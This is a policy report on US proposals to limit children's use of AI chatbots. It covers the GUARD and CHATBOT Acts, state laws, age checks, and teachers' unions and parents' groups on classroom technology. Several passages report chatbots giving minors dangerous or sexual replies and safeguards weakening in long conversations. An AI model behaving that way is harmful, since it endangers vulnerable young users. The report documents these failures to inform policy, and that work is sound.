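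*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American AI companies and found that all six used customers' chats to train their models by default. In Common Sense Media's survey, 71 percent of children recognised that chatbots might use what they type for training, but only 24 percent were sure. In a survey of 2,290 mothers that Vilcarino reports, 39 percent either did not know that technology tools collected their children's data or did not understand how.

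This is strong evidence that companies collect sensitive data, but not that children have suffered as a result. In the clearest incident so far, two security researchers found in January 2026 that Bondu, which makes stuffed animals with a built-in chatbot, had left more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations open to anyone with a Google account. The company closed the gap quickly, and there was no sign that anyone had misused the transcripts. But the damage from a leak may take years to appear, so the lack of known victims is not very reassuring. Many people would also consider the loss of privacy a harm in itself, even if nobody misuses the data.

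### Have the companies made chatbots safer?

The companies have changed their products for minors considerably since the first lawsuits. Character.AI went furthest, banning open-ended chat for under-18s. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter settings to those it judged under 18. That month Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

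In an early test in October 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around ChatGPT's parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. The controls depend on an account, and Common Sense Media notes that people can use ChatGPT without one. Common Sense Media's figures on 9-year-olds, published a year after OpenAI introduced the controls, show how little a stated minimum age achieves by itself. They do not show whether the newer age estimates work, because children were asked whether they had ever used a chatbot, so their answers could include use before the changes.

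Safeguards inside a conversation can become less reliable as it goes on. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory published tests of how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI respond to teenagers' mental health problems. The chatbots often handled explicit mentions of suicide well in short exchanges, but did worse in long conversations, where the warning signs emerged gradually, as they might with a real teenager. OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its own safeguards could weaken in this way. Common Sense Media still rates using such chatbots for mental health support as an "unacceptable risk" for teenagers.

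A chatbot's failure in 2025 does not prove that the current version would fail, because companies have replaced the underlying models several times since then. But such a failure does make a company's announcement of a new safeguard weak evidence until outsiders have tested the safeguard in long, realistic conversations. Companies have records of how often their systems detect a minor in crisis and what the chatbot writes next. They could provide better evidence by letting independent researchers compare those records from before and after each change.

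### Which harms, products and ages?

The case against companion chatbots for minors is strongest on dangerous and sexual replies. Tests by different groups reached similar results, the chat logs in lawsuits are consistent with them, and the possible harm is so severe that even a low rate would matter. General-purpose chatbots handle crises better, but they also fail, and they have many more young users. A rule that covered only companion chatbots would not cover the product in the Raine case.

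The evidence that chatbots weaken learning applies to teenagers using general-purpose chatbots to get answers in maths. It does not extend to every AI tool for students, and we can infer little from it about essays or history. Emotional dependence is a plausible danger for lonely children, particularly with companion chatbots, but nobody has shown that chatbots cause loneliness in children generally. On privacy, all the main consumer chatbots certainly collect data, but the later consequences are mostly unknown.

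The largest gap in the evidence is on younger children, since most of this research concerns teenagers. The testers posed mainly as adolescents, the pupils in the Turkish experiment were in high school, and McBain's survey began at age 12. There is good evidence that children under 12 use chatbots, but almost none on how chatbots affect them. The AFT's proposed ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools therefore rests mainly on caution. That caution may well be sensible, since young children are less able to recognise a bad answer, and only 35 percent of children aged 9 to 17 know that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

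## What would the proposed limits on children's access do?

The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots, even if their parents approve, and make companies check that users are adults. The Cruz–Schatz bill would let parents decide. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Chatbot laws already in force in California and New York require warnings and safety procedures but let children keep using the products.

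### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee later replaced the whole text with a narrower one. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions, with the old wording struck out. Some of the best-known criticism of the bill concerns the old version.

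The bill originally defined an AI companion as any chatbot that gave "adaptive, human-like responses" and was designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The committee's definition depends on what the chatbot does. It must simulate a "sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user, either by repeatedly expressing affection or by taking part in exchanges where the user discloses feelings. It also qualifies if it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". A Character.AI character clearly fits this definition, but an airline's booking assistant does not, because the bill excludes programs that can only discuss a narrow subject.

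Anyone who wanted to use a companion would need an account. When the Act took effect, 180 days after becoming law, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until an age check showed that its owner was an adult, and shut out anyone the check identified as a minor. The bill makes no exception for parental consent and applies the same rules to a 17-year-old as to a 7-year-old.

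The notices apply more widely, to all chatbots offered to the public and to users of every age. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. The committee dropped a requirement to repeat this disclosure every 30 minutes. The chatbot may not claim to be human or a licensed professional, such as a therapist or doctor. It must also tell users, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Surprisingly, given the deaths that prompted the bill, it does not require chatbots to give suicidal users a crisis line number.

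A company that broke these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation. The bill also creates two crimes, each punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or show them certain erotic material. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-harm or violence. In both cases, prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it, so one unforeseeable reply would probably not be enough to convict. The committee raised the maximum fines from $100,000 but narrowed the second crime, which originally covered a chatbot that "encourages" or "promotes" suicide.

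The federal attorney general would enforce the ban, the age checks and the notices. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not collect fines. The bill gives parents no right to sue.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, in what The Record called a bipartisan vote. On the same day, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the original, broader wording. It would require everyone to have an account and an age check to use any chatbot, including ChatGPT, although the ban would still cover only companions. Foushee seems to want stricter limits than either bill sets. In the Office of Rep. Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces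 Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), she said that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots."

The Senate bill had 19 cosponsors when it reached the calendar on 11 May and became available for a vote of the full Senate, as Duball noted in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. There was no sign of a vote by early December. The bill will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Josh Hawley's office listed the National Parents Union and the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, among the bill's supporters. The list did not include the AFT or Moms for Liberty, but it was incomplete.

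### How would a company check a user's age?

The committee's text of the GUARD Act, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), lists several acceptable ways for a company to check a user's age. The company could ask for government identification, or rely on the user's account with a bank, an app store or the maker of the phone's operating system, if the age on that account came from verified identification. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether a user is an adult. Asking for a birth date or having users tick a box would not be enough.

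In a typical identity check, the user photographs a driving licence and then their own face. A contractor compares the two and tells the chatbot company whether the user is an adult. If an app store has already checked the user's age, it can pass on the result without the document, so the chatbot company learns less about the user. A third method estimates age from a photograph or from behaviour, as OpenAI does. This requires no document but can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company that relied on estimates would have to ask many young adults for identification or let some minors in.

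None of these methods shows who is using the account a week later. A teenager could borrow an older brother's login or ask him to sit for the photograph. The GUARD Act deals with this partly by requiring companies to recheck accounts periodically. It also bars them from treating someone as an adult merely because that person shares a device or internet connection with an adult, as most children do at home.

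Companies and their contractors could collect only the data they needed for the check. They would have to encrypt it when they sent it and delete it when they no longer needed it, and they could never sell or share it. A company that deleted the data promptly would have to ask for it again at the next periodic check.

### Bills that leave the choice to parents

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced an alternative to the GUARD Act on 28 April 2026, two days before the committee voted on that bill. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, covers both general-purpose and companion chatbots and would ban neither. As introduced, it would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account" that a parent controls. Companies would have to notify a parent and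 get consent before a user aged 13 to 17 could open an account.

With a family account, a parent could limit the child's time on the chatbot and switch off notifications, purchases, rewards for frequent use and unprompted messages. The parent could also decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child tells it, read a full record of the conversations, and get an alert if the child tried to get around the controls. All these settings would start at the most protective level. The bill doesn't specify the most protective time limit, which could in theory be zero minutes.

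The parents of a teenager could also consent without opening a family account. The main settings would then stay fixed at the most protective level, but the parents would not get the transcripts. This might suit parents who trust their 16-year-old and want to keep the conversations private.

The bill's greatest weakness is that these duties apply only if a company knows that a user is under 18 or the circumstances make this reasonably clear. It expressly does not require age checks. A 12-year-old who enters a false birth date could therefore get an adult account, and no parent would hear about it. The bill also covers only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, so it may not cover one built into a social network or search engine.

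The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August. According to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide. These additions go beyond parental controls. The sponsors' summary, the committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), also describes a National Science Foundation study of how chatbots affect children's mental health and relationships.

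The AFT was missing from the committee's earlier collection of endorsements, but it is on the list of supporters that the committee published with the August vote. Moms for Liberty is not on that list. The union therefore supported a bill that would let a 15-year-old use a companion with a parent's permission, although its own plan calls for a total ban under 16. It may have considered an imperfect federal law better than none.

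The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, is also on the list of supporters. It favours "custodial accounts", which are similar to family accounts and put a parent in charge of the child's account. Both work only if the company learns that the user is a child and the right adult takes control.

### The KIDS Act

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. It combines many bills about children online, most of which concern social media, games and data. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) includes a short chatbot section, the SAFE BOTs Act, which covers users under 17.

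The section is much milder than the GUARD Act. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system when a minor first uses it and whenever the minor asks. If the minor raised suicide, it would have to give details of a crisis line. After three hours of continuous conversation, it would have to suggest a break. It could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. Companies would also need policies on sexual exploitation and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol. The section does not ban any product or require parental consent.

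Three hours is a long time for a child to talk to a chatbot without a pause, and a child who stopped briefly for dinner might never get the advice. The crisis-line rule is more useful because it addresses a specific failure that researchers and grieving parents have documented. But a chatbot can give a child a phone number and then continue a dangerous conversation.

Other parts of the Act could matter more in the long run. It would require a four-year study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health, covering loneliness, social isolation and self-harm. The study would follow the same young people over time, unlike the existing surveys. The Act would also have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) produce guidance on chatbots for parents and teachers.

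The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the Act. A company would be responsible if it knew, or should have known, that a user was a minor. The Act applies the same standard to social media platforms but does not require them to check ages. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) notes that some critics think these platforms would check anyway, to protect themselves from claims that they should have known. Chatbot companies could do the same under either this Act or the Cruz–Schatz bill.

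The Record's *House passes kids’ online safety bill, but Senate approval unlikely* reported that most senators preferred a rival bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, which includes a "duty of care", a general obligation on platforms to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate Commerce Committee approved that act at the same August session as the CHATBOT Act, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. The committee also approved bills on young people's privacy when they use AI and on AI toys at that session, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

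### Laws the states have passed

State legislators have moved faster, filling a gap left by Congress, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. Most proposals never become law, but California and New York already have companion chatbot laws in force.

California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which could include some general-purpose chatbots. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. When they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Unlike the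 GUARD Act, SB 243 gives people injured by a violation the right to sue, for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law has been in force since November 2025 and protects both adults and children. An AI companion must be able to detect expressions of suicidal thinking or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also make clear that it is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

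Washington State's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2225, in March 2026. It requires companies to tell users under 18 that a companion chatbot is not human, but exempts chatbots used for education. K-12 Dive found the same exemption in other state laws passed that year. Exemptions can greatly weaken a law, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their most important products.

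### A 15-year-old and three chatbots

Suppose Ana, who is 15, wants to talk to a character on a companion app, get help with algebra homework from ChatGPT, and use an AI tutor her school has bought.

Under the Senate's GUARD Act, the companion app would have to turn Ana away until she is 18, even if her mother gave permission. It is less clear whether she could use ChatGPT for algebra. She could if it did not count as a companion, but the definition applies to the whole chatbot, not to each conversation. If ChatGPT also comforts users who write about a break-up, a cautious company might decide that it counts. The company could then block minors or offer them a version that avoids emotional conversation.

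The GUARD Act would not restrict the tutor if it could discuss only schoolwork. It is less clear whether the act would restrict a tutor with a name and a personality, which Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, described to K-12 Dive as a "gray area". The committee's text may not cover a tutor sold only to school districts, because it applies only to chatbots that companies make "publicly available to end consumers".

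The Cruz–Schatz bill would require a parent's consent before Ana could open an account with either the companion app or ChatGPT, provided the companies knew her age. That makes it stricter about homework help than the Senate's GUARD Act. The bill would not require consent for the school's tutor, because it exempts products that mainly provide education.

Under the AFT's plan, Ana would have to wait until she was 16 to use the companion. She could use ChatGPT at home. She could also use the tutor if her district and teacher wanted it, because she is too old for the union's ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. Moms for Liberty's model policy doesn't cover companion apps at home, so her parents would decide. But she would need their written permission for the tutor, and probably for ChatGPT if homework counts as a school activity. She would also need her teacher's permission to use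 ChatGPT on graded work.

| What Ana wants | GUARD Act (Senate version) | Cruz–Schatz bill | AFT's plan | Moms for Liberty's model policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app at home | Banned until 18 | Allowed with a parent's consent | Banned until 16 | Not covered |
| Homework help from ChatGPT | Allowed, unless ChatGPT counts as a companion | Allowed with a parent's consent | Allowed | Probably needs a parent's written consent, and the teacher's permission for graded work |
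| The school's AI tutor | Probably allowed | Exempt | Allowed if the school chooses it | Needs a parent's written consent and the district's approval |
| An age check by the company | Required for companions | Not required | Not specified | Not covered |

The California and New York laws don't ban any of the three products, so Ana could use them all. The KIDS Act would not stop her either. If she were 11, the Cruz–Schatz bill would require a family account for ChatGPT, and the AFT's plan would keep the tutor out of her elementary school.

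These answers assume that everyone follows the rules. If Ana gave a false birth date, she might get past the Cruz–Schatz bill's limits without much trouble. The GUARD Act would make that harder, but she might respond by using a foreign website that ignored American law.

### Would age checks cost too much privacy?

The companion app would have to check the age of every user, including adults, to keep Ana out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that no method is safe, because collections of identity documents attract hackers and a check can link a person's real name to private conversations. People with the most to lose from being identified, including undocumented people, dissidents and survivors of abuse, may stay away. EFF also expects small companies to struggle with the cost, which would strengthen the largest ones. ITIF adds that the more accurate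 methods, such as identity checks, carry greater risks for privacy and free speech, while young people can easily get around many of the others.

Identity photos collected for age checks can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users. Many of those users had submitted the photos to challenge a decision about their age.

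Supporters of the GUARD Act can reply that the committee greatly reduced the number of people affected. Under the Senate version, an adult who uses a chatbot only to write letters or plan a holiday would not need an age check, unless the chatbot counted as a companion. The restrictions on keeping and sharing data also help. EFF accepts that Congress narrowed the bill, but objects that adults would still have to hand over sensitive information for harmless uses. It gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child.

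The ban probably can't work without some loss of privacy. The best version would let an app store or phone confirm that a user is an adult without passing on a name. The bill allows this but does not require it, so a company could still ask everyone for a passport or driving licence. The House version would be much harder to defend because it would impose the same burden on people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

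### Which chatbots would count as companions?

EFF's other main objection was that the original definition was so vague that companies would block minors from ordinary services. For example, EFF argued, a seller might avoid liability by closing its customer-service chatbot to minors, so a teenager with a problem order couldn't use it. The exclusion for narrow programs already made this example doubtful, and the committee's new definition makes it more so, because a chatbot that tracks parcels does not simulate a relationship.

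The objection is stronger for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They can discuss almost anything, so the exclusion does not help them, and people often talk to them about their own feelings. The committee's wording does not define how much emotional conversation makes a chatbot a companion. Penalties of up to $250,000 per violation give companies good reason to be cautious.

But a definition that clearly excluded general-purpose chatbots would have excluded the one in the Raine case. Congress could avoid this dilemma by regulating particular features, such as declarations of love or attempts to keep a child from leaving, in every chatbot that minors use. The AFT's contract with Microsoft does something similar for educational products. This approach would be harder to enforce than a ban, because officials would have to examine conversations to check whether a company had complied.

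### Would a ban cut children off from help?

ITIF objects that a ban would deprive minors of companions' benefits. A shy teenager, for example, might practise a difficult conversation with a companion before having it with a person. ITIF also argues that most young users treat companions as tools and do not confuse them with friends. EFF argues that a rule treating a 17-year-old like a 7-year-old leaves no room to grow up gradually.

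ITIF's objection that a ban would cut minors off from useful help is weaker for companions than for chatbots in general. In the test by Brewster and colleagues, companions handled adolescents' health crises far worse than general-purpose chatbots did. A ban covering only companions would leave most of the useful help available, from the chatbots that handled these crises better. The objection would be much stronger if companies responded by closing general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT to minors.

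The argument about age is harder to answer, because the evidence does not show that 18 is a better threshold than 16, and the AFT chose 16. A law could ban companion chatbots for younger children and let parents decide for older teenagers, but neither the GUARD Act nor the Cruz–Schatz bill does this.

### Can parents do the job instead?

Ambrose prefers better parental controls, transparency, and safeguards against documented harms. This approach respects differences between families, and a parent may know things about a child that no legislator could. It also avoids making every adult go through an age check.

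Fairplay and some bereaved parents object that parental controls leave families to manage a danger that companies created. McQue reported that Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana, from Colorado, started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. A family account can give a parent a full record of a child's conversations, but only if the parent knows the account exists and has time to read the record. The accounts would therefore do least for children with inattentive parents. Pew's survey suggests that many parents do not know their teenager uses chatbots.

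Some parents may also see too much. A gay teenager who has not come out, or one with a violent father, may have good reason to keep a conversation private. Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for how teenagers use AI. The criticism is partly unfair, since parents of teenagers can consent without opening a family account, and so without reading transcripts. But teenagers would still have to ask a parent before opening an account, and some would give up the chatbot or lie about their age instead.

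Parental controls and duties on companies can work together. A company can prevent its chatbot from discussing suicide methods with any child, while parents decide how long their child may use it. The amended Cruz–Schatz bill moves toward combining the two, but it still requires no age check, so its protections may not reach children who hide their age.

### What have the courts decided?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a state or Congress may ban minors from companion chatbots. The closest precedent is a June 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding a Texas law that requires pornography websites to verify users' ages. The Congressional Research Service explains that the court applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must advance an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

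That ruling is of limited help to supporters of age checks, because the Texas law concerned sexual material that states may lawfully keep from minors, whereas a conversation with a companion may be about football or loneliness. In cases that did not involve obscenity, some courts have struck down limits on minors' access to online platforms under "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it has to. Hawley's bill declares that protecting children from companions is "a compelling governmental interest", evidently with such a challenge in mind, but judges do not have to accept that declaration.

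Whether the limits survive in court may depend largely on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit declined to hold that it was in May 2025, but that was an early ruling in a case that later settled. Even if other courts did the same, adults could still argue that the age check burdens their own right to speak and receive information. Rules that only require a company to disclose a plain fact, such as that its chatbot is a machine, have a better chance of surviving because courts sometimes apply a more lenient test to them.

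## Where have conservative parents and teachers' unions worked together?

The clearest case is Iowa, where the state teachers' union backed a bill, co-written by a founding member of a Moms for Liberty chapter, to limit young children's screen time in class. The limit became law in May 2026. In Missouri, a union and a different conservative parents' group both supported a similar bill, but unions in Kansas and Vermont opposed such restrictions. All four unions belong to the NEA, not the AFT, and all four bills dealt with screens, not chatbots. Utah, New York City and Los Angeles have restricted AI itself, but there is no sign that Moms for Liberty campaigned for those decisions.

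| Place | What the measure limits | Teachers' union | Parents' group in favour | Last known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Digital instruction up to fifth grade | NEA affiliate in favour | Moms for Liberty | Law, signed 20 May 2026 |
| Missouri | Devices in elementary schools | NEA affiliate in favour | Defending Education | Passed the House, then went to the Senate |
| Kansas | Devices in elementary schools, with opt-outs at all ages | NEA affiliate against | None reported | Failed in 2026 |
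| Vermont | Classroom technology, through parental opt-outs | NEA affiliate against | None reported | Still a proposal on 1 May |
| Utah | AI in grading, and devices up to sixth grade | None reported | Probably Utah Parents United | Law, in effect from 1 July |
| Los Angeles | Devices, then AI on school devices | No formal position reported | Schools Beyond Screens (on devices) | Both adopted |
| New York City | AI up to eighth grade | None reported | None reported | Adopted |
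| Chicago | Generative AI in all schools | None reported | None reported | A pledge by school-board candidates |

### Iowa's 60-minute limit

Samantha Fett, a Republican state representative, helped found the Moms for Liberty chapter in Warren County, south of Des Moines. She wrote the Iowa bill, *House File 2451*, with a Democrat, Heather Matson. It proposed a limit of 60 minutes of "digital instruction" per school day from kindergarten to fifth grade (about age 11). Digital instruction meant any lesson, assignment or test on a laptop, tablet or software platform. State tests, computer science classes, technology for pupils with disabilities and teachers' demonstrations on a projector would not count towards the hour.

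Elementary schools would also have to publish a list of the apps they use. Before a district adopted or renewed a programme to give every pupil a device, its board would have to complete a checklist on the device's purpose, its suitability for the age group, the limits of its web filter and the handling of pupils' data.

NBC News reported that the bill would let parents opt their children out of devices at school, but the text did not require districts to offer an opt-out. It gave parents a right to request further reductions and required districts to publish "information regarding opt-out options".

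A House subcommittee took up the bill on 17 February. Melissa Peterson, the lobbyist for the Iowa State Education Association, said the union supported it "100%", according to Radio Iowa's *Bill calls for screen time limits in Iowa's elementary classrooms* (2026). She argued that children learn important life skills from dealing with teachers and classmates in person, and she liked that the limit stopped at fifth grade. Deb Davis, a former school-board member from Johnston, a Des Moines suburb, testified that schools had given their youngest pupils more screen time without "clear academic gains", and that teachers were spending more of their time policing screens.

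Most of the reservations came from school administrators. Iowa's online academies asked for an exemption because their pupils spend the whole school day at a computer. Groups representing urban and rural districts wanted assurance that schools would not have to buy textbooks to replace material they already had on laptops. That worry was reasonable, but laptops are expensive too. *America's tech-filled classrooms are facing a backlash against school-assigned devices* (Gecker, 2026) reports that the school district in Fresno, California, spends $4 million a year repairing and replacing them. Partly to save money, the district told its 40,000 elementary pupils to return the laptops they had taken home.

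### How a bipartisan limit passed on party lines

Legislators attached the screen limit to Republican Governor Kim Reynolds's much larger health bill, which she called her "Make America Healthy Again" package. The bill banned some food dyes from school meals, restricted what people could buy with food assistance, and let pharmacists sell ivermectin without a prescription. Ivermectin is an anti-parasite drug that some people wrongly believe can treat COVID and cancer. Iowa Public Radio's *House passes Reynolds' bill to continue SNAP restrictions* (2026) quotes Austin Baeth, a Democratic legislator and physician, as saying Republicans had crafted the package "with politics" and not with science.

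The House added the screen limit on 3 March by 93 votes to 2 (Iowa House of Representatives, *House Journal*, 2026). It then passed the whole package by 65 to 30. Fett voted for both the limit and the package, while Matson, who had helped write the limit, voted for it but against the package.

After the Senate amended the package, the House passed it again on 20 April, 61 to 31. The Iowa House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2026) for that day lists Fett in favour and Matson against. The Senate gave final approval a week later, 30 to 16, with the parties on opposite sides (Iowa Public Radio, *Bill to continue SNAP restrictions and limit school screentime*, 2026). Reynolds signed it on 20 May alongside Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the federal health secretary (Gruber-Miller, *Iowa MAHA law limits SNAP purchases and school screen time*).

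The 93-to-2 vote is the best measure of what legislators thought about screens in elementary schools, because the later votes mainly reflect a dispute over ivermectin and food assistance. For the same reason, the union's "100%" support for the original bill does not show that it supported the governor's package. The state's school boards took no side on that package, and their only stated concern was the cost of food without the banned dyes, according to IASB's *2026 Legislative Session Bill Summaries* (2026).

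The final law kept the 60-minute limit, banned devices at recess, and gave the online academies their exemption. It gave parents less than Fett and Matson had proposed. The Iowa Department of Education's *HF 2676*, a guide for schools, says districts must tell parents of their right to request further reductions, but it lists no duty to publish opt-out options or agree to a request.

The law does not single out AI, so an Iowa third-grader could spend the whole hour with an AI tutor. Assessments do not count towards the hour, and the Iowa Department of Education's guide lists Amira, the AI reading program, as an example. The law also sets no time limit for pupils in grades 6 to 12, who use chatbots most. For those grades it only created a working group on the effects of school technology, which must report by 31 December 2026, according to the department.

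### How closely did the two sides work together in Iowa?

Fett was a member of Moms for Liberty, and her legislative aide, Teri Patrick, was education chair of the group's chapter in Polk County, which includes Des Moines. After the House vote in March, Moms for Liberty celebrated "a bipartisan win for Iowa students" on Facebook and posted a clip praising Matson, a Democrat.

The union lobbied for the bill knowing that the founder of a Moms for Liberty chapter had sponsored it. Peterson told NBC News that Moms for Liberty was welcome at the table if its members wanted "to use their powers for good". The two groups did more than happen to agree, but their cooperation consisted of public support for one bill, and there is no known joint letter, event or campaign. It was mainly the legislators who wrote the bill who brought the two sides together.

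The Iowa case is also weak evidence of an alliance with the AFT. In the same NBC News report, Weingarten said she was glad that Moms for Liberty had joined teachers in the fight over ed tech. Descovich offered to work with state unions but still called the national ones, which include the AFT, "despicable". Neither Weingarten nor the AFT is known to have had any part in the Iowa bill.

### Why other unions objected

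Missouri's bill started out stricter than Iowa's. The first draft limited digital instruction to 45 minutes a day up to fifth grade, required 70 percent of pupils' work to be on paper, made cursive compulsory, and barred homework that needed a computer. Kathy Steinhoff, a Democratic legislator and former teacher, told Carrillo (2026), in *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits*, that she at first thought she could never support it. She understood the research behind the bill, but thought teaching was "a bit of an art" that legislators should not turn into a checklist.

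After educators complained, the legislators removed the fixed limits. The new version required each district to write its own policy for elementary schools and created a state council to study classroom technology. Steinhoff voted for it, though she considered even its 2027 deadline too tight. The Missouri affiliate of the NEA and Defending Education, a conservative parents' group, also both supported a bill to study and set limits on school devices. Here a union and conservative parents agreed, but neither the AFT nor Moms for Liberty took part, and the bill left the hardest decisions to school districts. By 1 May it had passed the House and was on its way to the Senate.

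In Kansas, the local NEA affiliate opposed a bill by Scott Hill, a Republican state senator, that would have banned technology from elementary schools with few exceptions. It would also have let parents of children of any age opt out of programmes that give each pupil a device. The Wichita public schools and organised parents in the Kansas PTA opposed the bill too. Education Week reported their objection that schools rely on devices for state tests and for managing classrooms. One superintendent also called the bill an attack on local control. The bill failed, and Hill plans to reintroduce it if he wins another term.

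The Iowa bill's limit of an hour a day did not apply to state tests, so the bill avoided the Kansas union's objection about testing. The limit also left teachers time to use a good maths program, which a near-total ban would not. The two unions may therefore have taken different positions more because of the details of the bills than because of their attitudes to conservative parents.

Vermont's dispute was over a bipartisan measure, introduced by Democrat Angela Arsenault, that would let parents opt their children out of classroom technology. Don Tinney, president of the state's NEA affiliate, objected that it would be "burdensome" for teachers to prepare a digital and a paper version of every assignment. A single child's opt-out could double the preparation for a class of 25. A time limit for the whole class avoids this problem because every pupil can do the same lesson.

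School districts have raised similar difficulties. Gecker reported that parents in Lower Merion, a wealthy suburb of Philadelphia, petitioned for the right to opt out of devices during school, and the district replied that this was not possible. Districts could reduce the burden by keeping a shared stock of paper assignments, but somebody would have to write and update them.

The opt-out was still a proposal on 1 May. Arsenault and another Democrat, Edye Graning, had also wanted ed tech platforms to meet state standards before schools could use them, but Vermont's education agency said it lacked the capacity to write them. Under the version that passed the House, the agency would only have to keep a register of platforms and report on how it might develop standards. The agency's lack of capacity is also relevant to Descovich's call to license AI products for children, which would need an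 agency with much more expertise.

Tinney's objection is a bigger problem for Moms for Liberty's own AI policy. That policy lets pupils use AI only if their parents opt in, so many more pupils would need a separate assignment. A teachers' union could easily support a limit on classroom AI and still oppose this way of imposing it.

### Utah, Los Angeles, New York and Chicago limit AI

Utah's law is the only one of these state measures known to restrict AI directly. It bars schools from using AI to grade pupils' work or make high-stakes decisions about their learning. Moms for Liberty's model policy is more lenient and allows some AI grading. But a ban on AI grading does not limit pupils' access to chatbots.

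The law also requires school boards to keep devices out of the classroom up to third grade, with a few exceptions, and to stop sending them home with pupils in grades 4 to 6. It took effect on 1 July 2026, but the state board of education has until the end of the year to write a policy for schools. NBC News names Utah Parents United among the conservative groups whose members testified for limits on ed tech, presumably in their own state. No union is reported to have played a part in the Utah law.

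In Los Angeles, parents started the campaign. Lila Byock began asking questions when her 11-year-old son's school penalised him for not bringing his iPad to a PE class. She founded Schools Beyond Screens, which grew to thousands of parents. They spent months petitioning, demonstrating and speaking at board meetings. In April 2026 the school board voted unanimously to remove devices until second grade, set daily and weekly limits for older pupils, and block YouTube on school devices.

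United Teachers Los Angeles, the district's teachers' union, belongs to both the AFT and the NEA. Its known contribution was a $1.6 billion figure for the district's ed tech contracts, which the board ordered the district to audit. This is the closest any AFT local came to a parents' campaign in these cases, and the union was objecting to technology spending in general. The parents' group has no reported link to Moms for Liberty.

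The district later imposed a moratorium on AI on school devices for the 2026–27 school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*. Hours earlier, New York City had blocked AI for about 600,000 pupils from preschool to eighth grade and limited high-school pupils to specific uses. Axios quotes Nicki Petrossi, a mother who co-founded the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, and a lawyer for Fairplay, but does not credit either organisation with the bans.

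New York's decision is closer to what the AFT wants than any of the state laws are. The union demands an end to student-facing AI in elementary schools, and the decision goes further by also covering middle school. The AFT approves of the policy, but that isn't evidence that its New York affiliate, the UFT, campaigned for it.

Chicago had not adopted a ban when Axios published its report, but school board candidates were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium on generative AI in the city's schools. Those who win would still need the board to vote for it. The Chicago Teachers Union is an AFT local, but the Axios report does not mention it or say who wrote the pledge.

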